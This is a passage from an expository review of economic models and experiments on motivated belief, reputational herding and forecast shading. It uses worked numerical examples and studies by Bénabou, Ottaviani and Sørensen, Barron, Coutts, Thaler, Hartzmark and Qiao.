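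*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) examines when one member's denial of bad news makes denial more attractive to the others. In the model, everyone sees the same news, so nobody has reason to copy a colleague who might know more. Each member either accepts bad news and stops working on the project, or denies it and keeps working. Members' payoffs depend on both their own work and everyone else's, and while they wait for the outcome, they feel hope or dread in proportion to what they expect.

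Some invented numbers that fit his equations show how it works. Say that a fifth of each member's result comes from her own work and four fifths from her colleagues'. If everyone works, the project gains each member 1 when the news is good, which happens 80% of the time, and loses each of them 1 when it is bad. Working costs 0.1, and hope or dread is worth a quarter of the expected result. Bad news now arrives, and one member has these payoffs:

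| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues deny the news |
|---|---|---|
| She faces the news | 0 | −1.00 |
| She denies the news | −0.05 | −0.95 |

If her colleagues face the news, everyone stops and nothing is lost. If she alone denied it, she would lose 0.1 in work and 0.2 in damage, more than the 0.25 she would gain in hope. If her colleagues deny the news, they do 0.8 in damage whatever she does. Facing the news then adds 0.2 in dread. Denying it adds 0.3 in work and damage but replaces the dread with 0.15 in hope, which makes denial slightly better. The hope is smaller than before because a habitual denier is partly aware that she forgets bad news, so she trusts her good memories only 80%. Either realism or denial can therefore persist in the same group, although denial leaves every member at −0.95, compared with 0 under realism.

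Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". Her colleagues have made the truth harder to bear without persuading her of anything. The effect reverses when carrying on would help the others even if things are going badly, as effort does in a sports team. Her colleagues' optimism then makes the bad news less frightening, so she can face it.

In the model, denial is most contagious where people share a fate and can't easily leave, and where the bad outcome is rare but disastrous. Denial also spreads downward, because leaders' decisions affect their subordinates more than the reverse. A start-up whose staff hold shares they can't sell fits this description well. If the founder is in denial, the sincere agreement of fifty employees would add little evidence for his forecast.

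Bénabou acknowledged that there was no formal study of motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market, so he relied on case histories. Investigators of the space shuttle accidents found that NASA staff had repeatedly redefined worsening faults as acceptable. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, employees held on average 58% of their pension savings in company stock, and most never moved it, though they could have at nearly any time. These cases fit the model but don't prove it, because many people leave their pension savings alone out of inertia, and the NASA staff may have made an honest mistake about the risk.

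### Can people afford false beliefs?

Economists have long objected that people lose out when they act on false beliefs, so those with a lot at stake should learn to be accurate. Brunnermeier and Parker agree that large biases do serious harm, and their theory predicts that beliefs become more accurate as people have more to lose. But they argue that small biases do very little harm, and that for people who care about the future, expectations also affect how they feel while they wait for it. They add that realists would not necessarily drive out optimists, because people whose bias shrinks when it becomes harmful are hard to exploit, and many environments reward those who take more risk.

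People do not always correct a belief in time, even when being wrong could harm them badly. The founder may sensibly carry on even at a 10% chance of success, so believing 60% when the evidence supports 30% doesn't change his decision. The overestimate matters to that decision once the evidence supports less than 10% and he ought to stop, and by then he may have become practised at explaining failures away. Kunda gives the example of people who play down the early symptoms of skin cancer and may die as a result.

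### Can the theory explain any mistake?

A more serious objection is that the theory can be made to fit almost any error, because some values of *S* and *A* will produce the gap between any *p* and *q*. It can even explain pessimism. Bénabou and Tirole point out that a student who needs to keep working may benefit from thinking that earlier exams were easy. In the 1970s psychologists raised a related objection, that people might reach flattering conclusions because these seemed likelier given what they already believed, not because they wanted them to be true.

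Kunda replied that some experiments assign at random what participants wish to be true. Being told that a man will be your opponent in a trivia game gives you no information about how much history he knows. She also cited experiments in which people changed their attitudes after acting against them, but not when a tranquilliser had suppressed their physical arousal. An explanation based only on expectations does not easily account for that result.

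Bénabou and Tirole offer three signs that separate motivated belief from ordinary error. Motivated belief leans in whichever direction serves the person, does not diminish with education or analytical skill, and provokes anger when challenged. Anger is weak evidence, since an expert who is tired of bad arguments gets angry too. A belief that persists among well-informed people is also ambiguous evidence, because they may know something others don't. Direction is the best of the three signs, provided that someone other than the forecaster chooses the stake and the researcher states the expected bias in advance. If randomly switching the side people have a stake in doesn't change their beliefs, the theory has failed for that case.

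The theories also differ on how accuracy stakes affect bias. Brunnermeier and Parker predict that bias shrinks as the consequences of error get worse. Kunda suspected that it could grow when a person also wants a particular answer, because someone with more to lose would work harder to justify that answer. She wrote in 1990 that nobody had seriously tested this combination. If higher accuracy stakes increased bias, that would count against Brunnermeier and Parker's model, but a believer in motivated reasoning could accept either result. The complaint that the theory fits everything is therefore a fair one about the general idea, but much less fair about a model that makes a definite prediction.

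## Two other explanations: strategic statements and honest stubbornness

Forecasters may keep their real opinions to themselves. Economists have modeled several situations in which a forecaster who cares only about appearing skilled will publish a number she doesn't believe. The forecasters in these models read the evidence correctly and gain nothing from either answer being true. Other forecasters say what they believe but barely revise their forecasts, because they started with different beliefs, distrust the source or misjudge how strong the evidence is.

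### Being wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, asked why managers copy each other's investments and ignore their own information. In their model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Each receives a private hint, favorable or unfavorable, about whether the investment will be profitable. Able managers get informative hints and the others get noise, but nobody, including the managers, knows who is able. Employers later judge the managers' ability from their decisions and the investment's outcome.

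Suppose the first manager invests and the second then gets a hint that the investment will fail. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that able managers tend to get the same hints, even when those hints are misleading. Two managers who disagree therefore both look less able. If they agree and the investment fails, employers can blame bad luck that would have misled any able manager. The second manager invests against his own information because being wrong alone would hurt his reputation more than being wrong along with the first manager.

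In a comment on the paper, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that managers will usually herd even if their hints are independent. Suppose half of managers are able and get the right hint 90% of the time, while the rest get it 50% of the time. A typical hint is then right 70% of the time. The investment starts with a 60% chance of paying off. The first manager gets a good hint, raises his estimate to 78% and invests. The second manager gets a bad hint, which exactly cancels the first manager's good one and puts his estimate back at 60%.

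If the investment gains $1 million when it pays and loses $2 million when it doesn't, the owners should expect to lose $200,000 at those odds, so they would want him to decline. But he thinks investing is more likely to look right than declining. If employers treat his decision as a plain report of his hint, they will put the chance that he is able at 64% after a correct call and 17% after a wrong one. He can expect them to put it at 45% on average if he invests and 36% if he declines, so he invests.

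Employers who recognize this learn nothing from his decision, and neither does a third manager watching him. In a long enough line of managers, herding is certain to start. If fifty analysts all publish 80%, their forecasts may therefore reflect the private information of only the first few. According to *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a later model with supporting evidence, people with a high reputation are less likely to herd, because they trust their own information more and a bad outcome harms them less.

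### The newcomer and the veteran

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, studied a single manager who wants to look like a fast learner and adjusts his investment in a project as he learns more about it. At first he exaggerates his own information. Later he becomes too conservative and is unwilling to change course when new information arrives.

Both habits come from the manager's wish to look able. Employers in this model can't see the truth about the project, so they judge him by how his decisions change. Able newcomers have better private information, so their honest opinions differ more from the prevailing view, and a newcomer who wants to look able exaggerates the difference. But an able veteran should have been roughly right for years, so a large revision now suggests that his earlier information was poor.

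Suppose the analyst who forecast 80% before the failed trial is a veteran. She now privately believes 36% and must decide what to publish. She faces the quadratic fine described earlier, up to $1,000, so publishing any other number raises her expected fine. Her clients initially think she is equally likely to be able or mediocre. They believe that after a trial like this, able veterans leave their forecast alone 50% of the time, cut it by 10 points 35% of the time, by 25 points 10% of the time and by 44 points 5% of the time. For mediocre veterans, they think the figures are 20%, 25%, 25% and 30%. Having clients certain that she is able, rather than certain that she is mediocre, is worth $420 to her.

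| She publishes | Clients' probability that she is able | Worth to her | Expected extra fine | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | $300 | $194 | $106 |
| 70% | 58% | $245 | $116 | $129 |
| 55% | 29% | $120 | $36 | $84 |
| 36% | 14% | $60 | $0 | $60 |

She does best to publish 70%, which lowers her public forecast by 10 points even though her private estimate fell by 44. If her reputation were worth only $100, she would do best to publish 36%, and if it were worth $1,000, she would do best to stay at 80%.

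The clients in this example assume that she believes her public forecasts. More sophisticated clients could infer a large change of mind from a small public revision. A 10-point cut from a veteran may reflect a larger change of mind than a 30-point cut from a newcomer. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) point out in *Reputational cheap talk* that the manager's decisions in Prendergast and Stole's model reveal everything he knows to an observer who understands his incentives.

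The model also depends on able people being right early. If they stand out mainly by learning faster later on, changing their minds could be a sign of ability, and veterans would have less reason to avoid it. The field evidence is mixed. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, cite a study by Lamont in which older forecasters deviated more from the consensus, and one by Chevalier and Ellison in which older fund managers invested more boldly. These findings look like the opposite of the model's jaded old-timers. However, a veteran who refuses to revise while everyone else does will also end up far from the consensus, so Lamont's result doesn't show how readily veterans revise their own forecasts.

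### Why wanting to look well informed spoils a forecast

Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that a forecaster who wants a reputation for accuracy generally won't report her best estimate, even if her clients eventually see the outcome and judge her sensibly.

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%. A forecaster has equally reliable private information pointing to 4%, so her honest forecast is halfway between the two, at 3%. If she publishes 3%, clients who take the forecast as honest will infer that her information pointed to 4%, and they will later judge her by how close that information came to actual growth. Since she expects growth of 3%, she expects to look a point off. If she publishes 2.5% instead, those clients will infer that her information pointed to 3%, which is the growth she expects. She therefore shades her forecast towards what everyone already believed. In general,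 if an honest forecast gives her own information a weight of *w*, the shaded one gives it *w*², here a quarter instead of a half.

Clients can't fix this by correcting for the shading, because she would then have a reason to shade again. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that in equilibrium, when both sides understand each other's incentives, she never reveals everything she knows. She can still credibly report something cruder, such as only whether growth will be above or below 2%. If actual growth typically differs from the shared expectation by about a point, clients who hear "above" will expect about 2.6%, whether her information pointed to 2.1% or to 4%. As their earlier paper *Professional Advice* (1999) puts it, the expert can credibly convey the direction of what she knows but not its intensity. Clients may therefore learn that a forecaster has become less confident without learning whether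 she has lost 5 points or 40.

Forecasters may still answer a simple yes-or-no question honestly if the shared expectation isn't too lopsided. By the formula in Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational cheap talk*, a forecaster whose hints are right 70% of the time will report them truthfully only if the shared probability is between 30% and 70%. In the herding example, the first manager faced a shared probability of 60%, inside that range, and the second faced 78%, outside it. Dissenters are therefore least likely to speak up when agreement is strongest, which is also when their information would be most useful.

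In the model, the forecaster also reports honestly if clients commit in advance to judging her only by the size of her error, much as a scoring rule does. She misreports when clients use the forecast to guess what she knew.

### Contests reward standing out

Many forecasters also compete for prizes. The Wall Street Journal, for example, has run a regular survey of economic forecasters and written up the most accurate one. A contest with a single winner tempts forecasters to do the opposite of shading and move away from the shared expectation. Most rivals are close to that expectation of 2%, so anyone who wins with a similar forecast is likely to share the credit. If a forecaster moves slightly further from 2% than her best estimate, she is barely less likely to be right, and fewer rivals will have forecasts near hers.

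Ottaviani and Sørensen calculated how far contestants' forecasts will depart from their beliefs when a contest has very many entrants. In the growth example, each contestant gives her own information a weight of about 0.62, so the forecaster who believes 3% publishes about 3.2%. The same private belief can therefore lead to a public forecast of 2.5%, 3% or 3.2%, depending on how people reward her.

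High forecasts tend to be too low when forecasters shade towards the shared expectation, and too high when they exaggerate. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies by Zitzewitz and by Bernhardt and colleagues that found strong exaggeration in stock analysts' earnings forecasts, as the contest model predicts. Keane and Runkle had questioned earlier tests of this kind because an unexpected event makes many forecasters wrong in the same direction, so a few surprises can look like many separate errors. The newer studies allow for that. On this evidence, stock analysts were not simply keeping their forecasts close to everyone else's, although they may still have been slow to revise their own past numbers.

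### Different priors and different trust

None of this applies to a forecaster who reports her beliefs honestly. She can still look stubborn to people who started with a different forecast, because the failed trial that lowers a forecast of 80% by 44 points lowers a forecast of 95% by only 22. But different priors can't explain why someone revises her forecast by less than the Bayesian benchmark, which already takes her prior into account. And if two people agree on the likelihoods, their forecasts will converge with enough further evidence.

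Disagreement lasts longer if people interpret the evidence differently. According to industry participants whom Ottaviani and Sørensen mention, professional forecasters seem to see much the same public data but interpret it using different models of the economy. *Simple Forecasts and Paradigm Shifts* describes people who use only part of the available information and may eventually switch to a different model. Such a forecaster could keep her view through several wrong forecasts and then change it all at once.

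People can also differ in how much they trust a source. Suppose a testing laboratory reports that the company's design is flawed. Before the report, the founder gave the design a 90% chance of being sound, and an outsider gave it 50%. Both thought the laboratory was equally likely to be competent, with reports that are right 90% of the time, or useless, with reports that are coin tosses. By Bayes' rule, the outsider's probability that the design is sound falls from 50% to 30%, and the founder's falls from 90% to 79%. The outsider's trust in the laboratory doesn't change, but the founder's probability that it is competent falls from 50% to 26%, because the report surprised him and a useless laboratory is more likely than a competent one to produce a report he finds surprising.

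When a founder responds to bad news by promptly disparaging the people who brought it, an onlooker could mistake the effect of the founder's prior for motivated belief, because a person with the same prior and no shares would have done the same. Thaler's fake-news experiment avoided this problem because participants had no reason to find one message more surprising than the other.

### Strong signals and weak ones

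The best-documented honest error, found by Augenblick and colleagues, is to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. They argue that people usually know which way a piece of news should shift their beliefs but not how far, so they guess a moderate amount.

Their first experiment had 500 participants and two decks of cards, a green one with more spades and a purple one with more diamonds. Participants saw one card, drawn from a deck they couldn't identify, and stated the probability that it came from each deck. By changing the mix of suits, the researchers could make a card nearly worthless as evidence or close to conclusive. In a 2023 draft, Augenblick and colleagues summarised the answers with a formula:

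perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here means the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, ignoring its sign. Participants treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were. They revised their beliefs too much when a card pointed to the right deck less than about 64% of the time, and too little when it did so more often. This helps explain why psychologists had long thought that people mostly underreact. In a survey of 21 earlier papers with some 500 versions of such experiments, no signal of this kind had been right less than 60% of the time.

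A follow-up varied the starting probabilities and found the same pattern. The researchers then asked 500 basketball fans to estimate each team's chance of winning at various points in a hypothetical game. A fourth-quarter basket is much stronger evidence of who will win than a first-quarter one, but the fans reacted too strongly to early baskets and too weakly to late ones. In the card experiments, people with less practice at the task made larger errors, as did those who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking.

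Augenblick and colleagues tested whether the error persists when people have more money at stake, using data on about 260,000 sporting events from a betting exchange and some 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in these markets, so they used a property that every Bayesian's beliefs must have. If uncertainty is measured as *p*(1 − *p*), the squared change in belief must on average equal the fall in uncertainty. For the analyst awaiting the prototype trial, both average about 0.054. If the squared changes average more than the fall in uncertainty, people are reacting to noise, and if they average less, people are learning too slowly.

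In both markets, the probabilities implied by prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was less informative. They generally moved too little closer to the outcome, when news was more informative. For options, the change came about two weeks before expiry. Prices are an imperfect measure of belief because they also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, and the time left is only a rough measure of how informative the news is. But the card experiments have neither problem and show the same pattern. Traders' stake in being accurate apparently did not remove it.

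### What each explanation predicts

The veteran who publishes 70% while believing 36% should be willing to bet on failure at her private odds, and if she owns shares in the company, she should want to sell them. Someone whose motivated belief really is 70% would do neither. Economists have applied this test by checking whether managers who packaged mortgages into securities were buying homes themselves. A strategic forecast should also change with the audience and the prize. A contest may lead a cautious forecaster to publish bolder forecasts right away, even though her beliefs and hopes haven't changed.

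Anonymous surveys may not reveal forecasters' private beliefs, although economists have run them since 1946 partly for that purpose. Ottaviani and Sørensen report an analysis by Stark which suggests that forecasters respond to similar incentives in anonymous and signed surveys. One likely reason is that professionals send the survey the same forecast they sell to clients.

A veteran protecting her record should be slow to revise whether the news is good or bad, since any revision suggests that she was wrong before. Motivated belief, by contrast, should make a founder slow to revise only when the news is bad.

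People can misjudge the strength of evidence without an audience or a stake, and participants in the card experiment had no reason to prefer the green deck. To measure motivated belief, researchers therefore need to compare people who have a stake with people who don't. If they use only Bayes' rule as the benchmark, they will blame the stake for an error that everybody makes. They can also test how people respond to weak bad news, which someone protecting a belief should find easy to dismiss, but someone who only misjudges strength should take too seriously.

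The formula from the card experiment implies that the average participant would treat the failed prototype trial as about 4.3 times as likely under a flawed design as under a sound one, instead of seven times, and would drop from 80% to 48% instead of 36%. If the analyst is still at 80%, this underreaction accounts for only about 12 of the 44 points she should have dropped.

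## Does a payoff tied to the answer bias the reading of evidence?

Economists have tested whether a stake in the answer changes how people read evidence by promising some participants a bonus if a particular answer is true, regardless of what they predict. They compare these participants' estimates with those of people who see the same evidence but are not promised the bonus. The researchers usually also pay for accurate predictions, to give participants a reason to report what they believe.

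Two of the main experiments summarise each person's reaction to evidence as a weight:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^weight

A weight of 1 means updating by Bayes' rule. If the analyst waiting for the prototype trial gave good news a weight of 1 and bad news a weight of 0.5, a pass would take her from 80% to the correct 92%, but a failure would take her only to 60% instead of 36%. If a bonus causes wishful thinking, people should give more weight to good news than to bad, and this difference should disappear when the bonus is removed.

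### A bonus for one answer

Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, looked for this gap with 222 participants in London and Berlin. They faced two urns, one with five blue balls and three red, the other with five red and three blue. A throw of a virtual die selected one urn, and participants knew the chance, from one in six to five in six, that it was the mostly blue one. They then saw five draws from the selected urn and re-estimated the probability after each one. Some participants would receive £10 if the urn was the mostly blue one and 10 pence if it wasn't. The others would receive 10 pence either way.

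A bonus like this gives cautious people a reason to misreport. Someone who stands to win £10 if the urn is blue can understate the chance of blue, so that a larger accuracy payment partly makes up for the lost bonus if the urn is red. Hanson recommended the same kind of insurance to a cold-fusion company. Here it could hide wishful thinking, so Barron measured how much each participant misreported known probabilities under the same payments and corrected for it. Participants did hedge, especially when the payment table made the opportunity obvious, but the estimated weights were similar with and without the correction.

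He found no wishful bias. The average weight was statistically indistinguishable from 1 for good and bad news, with or without the bonus. He also made 45 direct comparisons between estimates based on equivalent information, and none showed a significant difference. Individual reactions ranged from almost none to more than three times too strong. But most people gave good and bad news similar weights, so the average result was not due to optimists and pessimists cancelling each other out.

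The participants may have looked like good Bayesians partly because of the signals Barron chose. A ball pointed to the right urn 62.5% of the time, close to the 64% at which people in Augenblick and colleagues' card experiment switched from overreacting to underreacting. Their formula implies that people would treat such a ball as only about 3% stronger than it was. This doesn't undermine the comparison between people with and without the bonus, but we can learn little from the experiment about how people with a stake handle strong evidence, such as the failed trial.

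Coutts (2017), in *Good News and Bad News are Still News*, raised the bonus to $80. His 326 participants, recruited at New York University, estimated the chances of four events. Two depended on dice, one on whether they had correctly guessed the temperature in New York on a random day, and one on whether they or another participant had scored in the top 15% on a quiz. For each event, they drew a token from a bag that gave them either $80 if the event had happened or no stake in it. They then received three messages about whether it had happened, each with a two-thirds chance of being true. To remove the reason to hedge, Coutts paid either the stake or the accuracy payment, but not both.

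| | Weight on "yes" messages | Weight on "no" messages |
|---|---|---|
| Money or own quiz score at stake | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Nothing at stake | 0.58 | 0.81 |

People with a stake, for whom "yes" was good news, gave "yes" messages less weight than "no" messages. People with nothing at stake did almost exactly the same, so the stake can't have been the cause. Coutts traced part of the pattern to the mix of messages. People gave too little weight to whichever kind they saw less often, and 63% of the messages were "no" because the events were unlikely. Those who received two "yes" messages and one "no" gave "yes" a weight of 0.80 and "no" a weight of 0.56.

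In Coutts's quiz, participants gave bad news about their own score much more weight than good news (0.83 against 0.59), but treated the two about equally when judging somebody else's score. It would be a mistake to conclude from the quiz alone that people are too hard on themselves, because one of his dice events produced an even larger gap, and a roll of the dice has no bearing on anyone's self-image.

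Participants also did not change their estimate after 41% of the messages, and these non-responses accounted for all of their average underreaction. Only 9% of participants revised after every message. Forecasters who do not revise after a miss are therefore doing something that students commonly do in a laboratory, with or without a stake.

Barron counts three economics papers that found stronger reactions to good news than to bad news, three that found the opposite, and five, including his own, that found neither bias. He puts Charness and Dave (2017) in the first group. They also used payoffs to make participants prefer one answer, and their participants gave extra weight to evidence that agreed with what they already thought. This can look like wishful thinking when people already expect the answer they want. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, describes the same experiment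 as showing that people with a preferred answer came closer to Bayes' rule overall. Both descriptions can be correct, because people can lean towards good news and still make smaller errors in total.

### Pleasant news and flattering news

Barron suggests that people may process news about the outside world differently from news about themselves. In Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, by contrast, people become too optimistic because hopeful beliefs are pleasant. If pleasantness is enough to cause the bias, people should be biased toward any cheerful news, including news about the outside world.

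Thaler (2022), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tested this on about 1,500 Americans using the method of the earlier fake-news experiment. Participants estimated figures such as the survival rate of children with leukaemia, infant mortality or how happy other people are. A source then told them their guess was too high or too low, and they judged whether it was telling the truth. A Bayesian would again trust both messages equally.

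Participants rated good news 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7 points, so any bias toward good news was very small. The method could detect other biases. Participants rated news that suited their political party 5.3 points more likely to be true. They rated news that they had done better than they expected on the experiment's questions 8.5 points more likely to be true, though this estimate is less precise, with a standard error of 2.7 points. In a separate survey, most respondents expected good news to make people happier but not to bias them.

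None of Thaler's participants would gain personally from a higher leukaemia survival rate. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that pleasantness alone biases people, but not against Brunnermeier and Parker's full theory, which concerns a person's hopes for her own future. It also provides no direct evidence about shares.

The bias toward flattering news was concentrated among participants who had overestimated their performance. They trusted flattering news 11.8 points more than unflattering news, while the gap among those who had underestimated their performance was only 3.1 points and could have been due to chance. If forecasters are similar, those who start out most confident in their ability will also be the most biased in reading later evidence about it.

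Other research on self-image is less consistent. Coutts describes a study by Möbius and colleagues in which people gave too much weight to good news about whether they had scored in the top half on an intelligence test. The bias shrank when they judged a robot's score instead. Barron notes that Eil and Rao found such a bias in people's beliefs about their own beauty but not about their intelligence. Ertac found that people gave more weight to bad news about their performance. These studies differ in their signals and starting probabilities as well as their subject, and Coutts's results with dice show how much the signals and starting probabilities can matter. Drobner and Goerg (2024) ran a more informative experiment, which changed only how much the task mattered to people's self-image. People updated more optimistically when it mattered more.

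### Owning the thing

A founder both owns part of the company and hopes that its product works. Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2021), in *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs*, found that people react more strongly to news about things they own, whether the news is good or bad.

In the main experiment described in a 2019 draft by Hartzmark and colleagues, online participants spent points worth $2 on three of six assets that looked identical. Each asset had its own fixed but unknown chance of rising in any round. A rise added 6% to the price and a fall took off 5%. Participants watched all six prices for 15 rounds and repeatedly estimated each asset's chance of rising. They received the final value of their assets, plus $1 if a randomly selected estimate was within five percentage points of the true chance. The researchers analysed the 410 of 598 participants whose estimates clearly rose and fell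 with prices. The pattern was similar but noisier when they included everyone.

Owners put an asset's chance of rising 1.9 percentage points lower than non-owners did when it had lost money overall, and 5.2 points higher when it had gained more than 20%. Participants' estimates for assets they didn't own were close to the Bayesian benchmark, but they overreacted by about 20% to news about assets they did own. For example, they raised an estimate by 3.6 points after a price rise that should have added 3.

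These owners were too pessimistic about their assets after losses, whereas wishful thinking would have made them too optimistic whether the price rose or fell. If a founder overreacted by the same fifth, the failed trial would lower his estimate by about 53 points, from 80% to 27%, when the evidence supports a drop of 44 points, to 36%.

Hartzmark and colleagues argue that this happens because people pay closer attention to what they own and so read too much into the latest price move. To test this, they ran a version of the experiment in which participants bought three assets but gave estimates only for the three they *hadn't* bought. Participants overreacted to news about those assets as well. Closer attention made people's estimates less accurate, whereas Taleb and others expect a stake to help because it makes people look harder.

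The same thing happened with ordinary goods. The researchers gave people one of two battery packs and asked how much they would want for theirs, or would pay for the other. Without any customer ratings, owners wanted an average of $34.47 for a pack, while non-owners would pay $28.93. That gap roughly doubled after five-star ratings and disappeared after poor ones. People can therefore overvalue what they own and still take bad news about it seriously.

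Barron's bonus produced no such overreaction, possibly because his participants followed only one urn at a time, so the bonus couldn't draw their attention away from another. Hartzmark's participants always had at least one other asset to neglect, even in a version with only two.

Kuhnen, Rudorf and Weber (2017) found a different pattern in investment choices. People learned more from news that agreed with their earlier choice than from news that contradicted it. Whether people had a reason for their choice might explain the difference. Hartzmark's participants bought assets they knew nothing about, and the results were the same whether they chose the assets or received them at random. A falling price was unwelcome, but it didn't suggest that they had shown poor judgment. An investor who picked a share for a reason may take its fall as a sign that the reason was bad. This may be especially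 true of a founder who has had eight years to accumulate reasons.

### Evidence with two explanations

In an ordinary urn experiment, everyone knows what each ball means. A failed prototype trial is harder to interpret. If the trial was a fair test, the analyst should lower her estimate from 80% to 36%, but if the test equipment was faulty, the result means nothing and she should stay at 80%. She will end up somewhere in between if she considers both explanations, but if she settles on one, a slight preference could decide whether she ends up at 36% or 80%.

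Qiao tested this idea with 193 students at Purdue University. Each problem had two carts, and each cart held an urn X and an urn Y with different mixtures of purple and orange balls. The computer picked X or Y, separately picked a cart, and showed the student one ball from the chosen urn. The student then estimated the chance that the ball came from an urn X. X and Y paid the same in one half of the experiment, and X paid about 13 cents more in the other half.

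In one problem, X and Y were equally likely. In the first cart, 70% of the balls in X and 25% of those in Y were purple. In the second, 35% of the balls in X and 85% of those in Y were purple. A purple ball therefore implied a 74% chance of X if it came from the first cart and a 29% chance if it came from the second. The second cart was a slightly better explanation for the ball, because 60% of its balls were purple overall, compared with 47.5% in the first. A Bayesian averages the two chances, with more weight on the second cart, and puts the chance of X at 49%, while a student who uses only the better explanation puts it at 29%.

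Qiao models a preference for X as a multiplier on the odds of X, which also makes a cart seem to fit better if it points to X. For this problem the model gives the following estimates:

| Multiplier in favour of X | Student who averages both carts | Student who picks one cart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no preference) | 49% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 59% | 38% |
| 1.8 | 63% | 83% |

Between the last two rows, at a multiplier of about 1.7, the first cart starts to look like the better explanation. At that point, the student who picks one cart changes her mind about what the ball means, and her estimate jumps. She may sincerely believe she has only followed the evidence.

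Qiao used the half with equal payments to sort the students by method. By this classification, 132 averaged the explanations, 33 picked one, and 28 hardly moved from the starting probability. The 13-cent bonus raised the estimated chance of X by 1.7 percentage points overall. The increase was 8.4 points among those who picked one explanation and 0.5 points among those who averaged, where it could have been chance.

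The exact figures depend on how the sorting treats careless errors. Under a looser assumption, 63 students fall into the group that picks one explanation, and the effect there drops to 4.9 points, still well above the 0.1 points among those who averaged. Whether the students switched explanations is less certain. If they did, the bias should have been largest when a small preference was enough to change which cart seemed to fit better. The results leaned that way but were not statistically significant. In the problem above, only seven students fitted the single-explanation pattern closely enough to follow individually, and six of them jumped to roughly the estimate implied by the other cart when X paid more.

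Barron and Qiao disagree less than their conclusions suggest. An average shift of 1.7 points is small, and most of Qiao's students behaved much like Barron's. Qiao's experiment also shows that, even when the average shift is small, a trivial payment can sway a minority of people if the evidence can be read two ways.

Studies that Qiao reviews give mixed support to the idea that unclear evidence encourages wishful thinking. Mayraz (2011) found that randomly assigned stakes shifted people's beliefs toward the outcome that paid, and that the shift was larger when people were more uncertain. Engelmann and colleagues (2024) found wishful thinking about possible losses but not possible gains, and more of it when the evidence was ambiguous. But Hu and Papadokonstantaki (2025) studied feedback that mattered to people's egos, and found the bias strongest when people knew how accurate the feedback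 was and absent when its accuracy was ambiguous.

People can also protect their view of their own ability by changing what they believe about someone else. Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2024) gave participants feedback that depended on both their own performance and a teammate's. Participants distorted their beliefs about both in a way that protected their view of their own ability. A founder whose prototype fails might similarly reassess teammates or suppliers.

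### Waiting and remembering

These experiments mostly record beliefs moments after the evidence arrives, and the sessions end within an hour or two. Thaler's participants knew they would see all the correct answers at the end, which Thaler arranged partly to limit self-deception. Expecting to see the answers may make people more careful. According to Qiao's summary, Drobner (2022) found that people updated optimistically when they didn't expect to learn the truth soon, but neutrally when they did. Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts something similar, because denial is most comforting when the wait is long. Still, Thaler found bias about politics and performance even though the answers were coming, so bias doesn't always require a long wait.

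Memory can also bias beliefs after a person has updated correctly. Gödker, Jiao and Smeets found that investors remember too many of their gains and too few of their losses. An investor could react properly to every result, as Barron's participants did on average, and still become too optimistic later by forgetting losses. Similarly, people in Zimmermann's feedback experiment accepted bad results about their ability at first but remembered them less well a month later.

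If an asset in Hartzmark's market has risen five times and fallen ten times, its chance of rising in the next round is about 38% under the researchers' Bayesian benchmark. An owner who has forgotten three of the falls would estimate about 44%, despite reasoning correctly from what she remembers. Hartzmark's participants couldn't easily make this mistake, because the screen showed them the number of past rises and falls in every round. Most forecasters don't have such a count unless they keep written records.

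### From ten pounds to a livelihood

The sums in these experiments are tiny compared with a founder's stake. When the two urns are equally likely, a first blue ball raises the chance of Barron's £10 bonus by 12.5 percentage points, which is worth about £1.24 if that round counts for payment. For the founder with $50 million riding on the product, a fall in the chance of success from 80% to 36% costs $22 million in expected value.

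Barron acknowledges that his stakes were modest, and cites Coutts's $80 as a sign that size may not matter much. That is reasonable evidence about sums up to $80, though participants would receive the money only if the event happened and the payment draw came out in their favour. The founder's possible gain is more than 600,000 times larger. No laboratory could afford to test stakes across that range, and results from small stakes are a weak guide to the effect of such large ones.

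Theory doesn't settle whether larger sums cause more bias either. In the simplified formula *q* = *p* + *S*/*A*, the founder's shares can raise both *S* and *A*, so he could be no more biased than a student with a £10 bonus, or far more biased.

A livelihood also involves more than money. The founder has often had to defend his reasons for choosing the project, its failure would reflect on his ability, his evidence is open to more than one reading, and he may wait years for the answer. Several of these conditions produced bias in experiments where the money involved was trivial. A fund that holds the same number of shares but had no part in founding the company has a financial stake without most of these other conditions. This evidence therefore gives more reason to suspect motivated belief in the founder than in the fund. There is also reason to suspect it in a critic who owns no shares,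 because his standing depends on having been right.

The measured effects look small next to the 44 points by which the failed trial should move the analyst, but they could accumulate. Thaler's 8.5-point gap is roughly what would appear if people multiplied the odds of the flattering answer by 1.19 whenever they received a message. An analyst who did this once after the failed trial would end up at about 40% instead of 36%. Starting from 36%, doing it for each of ten further reports that contained no real information would bring the analyst back to about 76%. Nobody has shown that the bias repeats so regularly outside the laboratory. If it does, a founder who reads a stream of ambiguous progress reports could drift far from the evidence, though one who faces a single decisive trial will stay close to it.

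## Does paying for accuracy correct the bias?

A stake in accuracy can correct a motivated belief only if it affects how the forecaster forms that belief. Researchers have tested this by paying people for accurate answers to questions where they would prefer a particular answer to be true. Payment has helped mostly when people already knew the answer or could work it out by thinking harder.

### Bad news that fades

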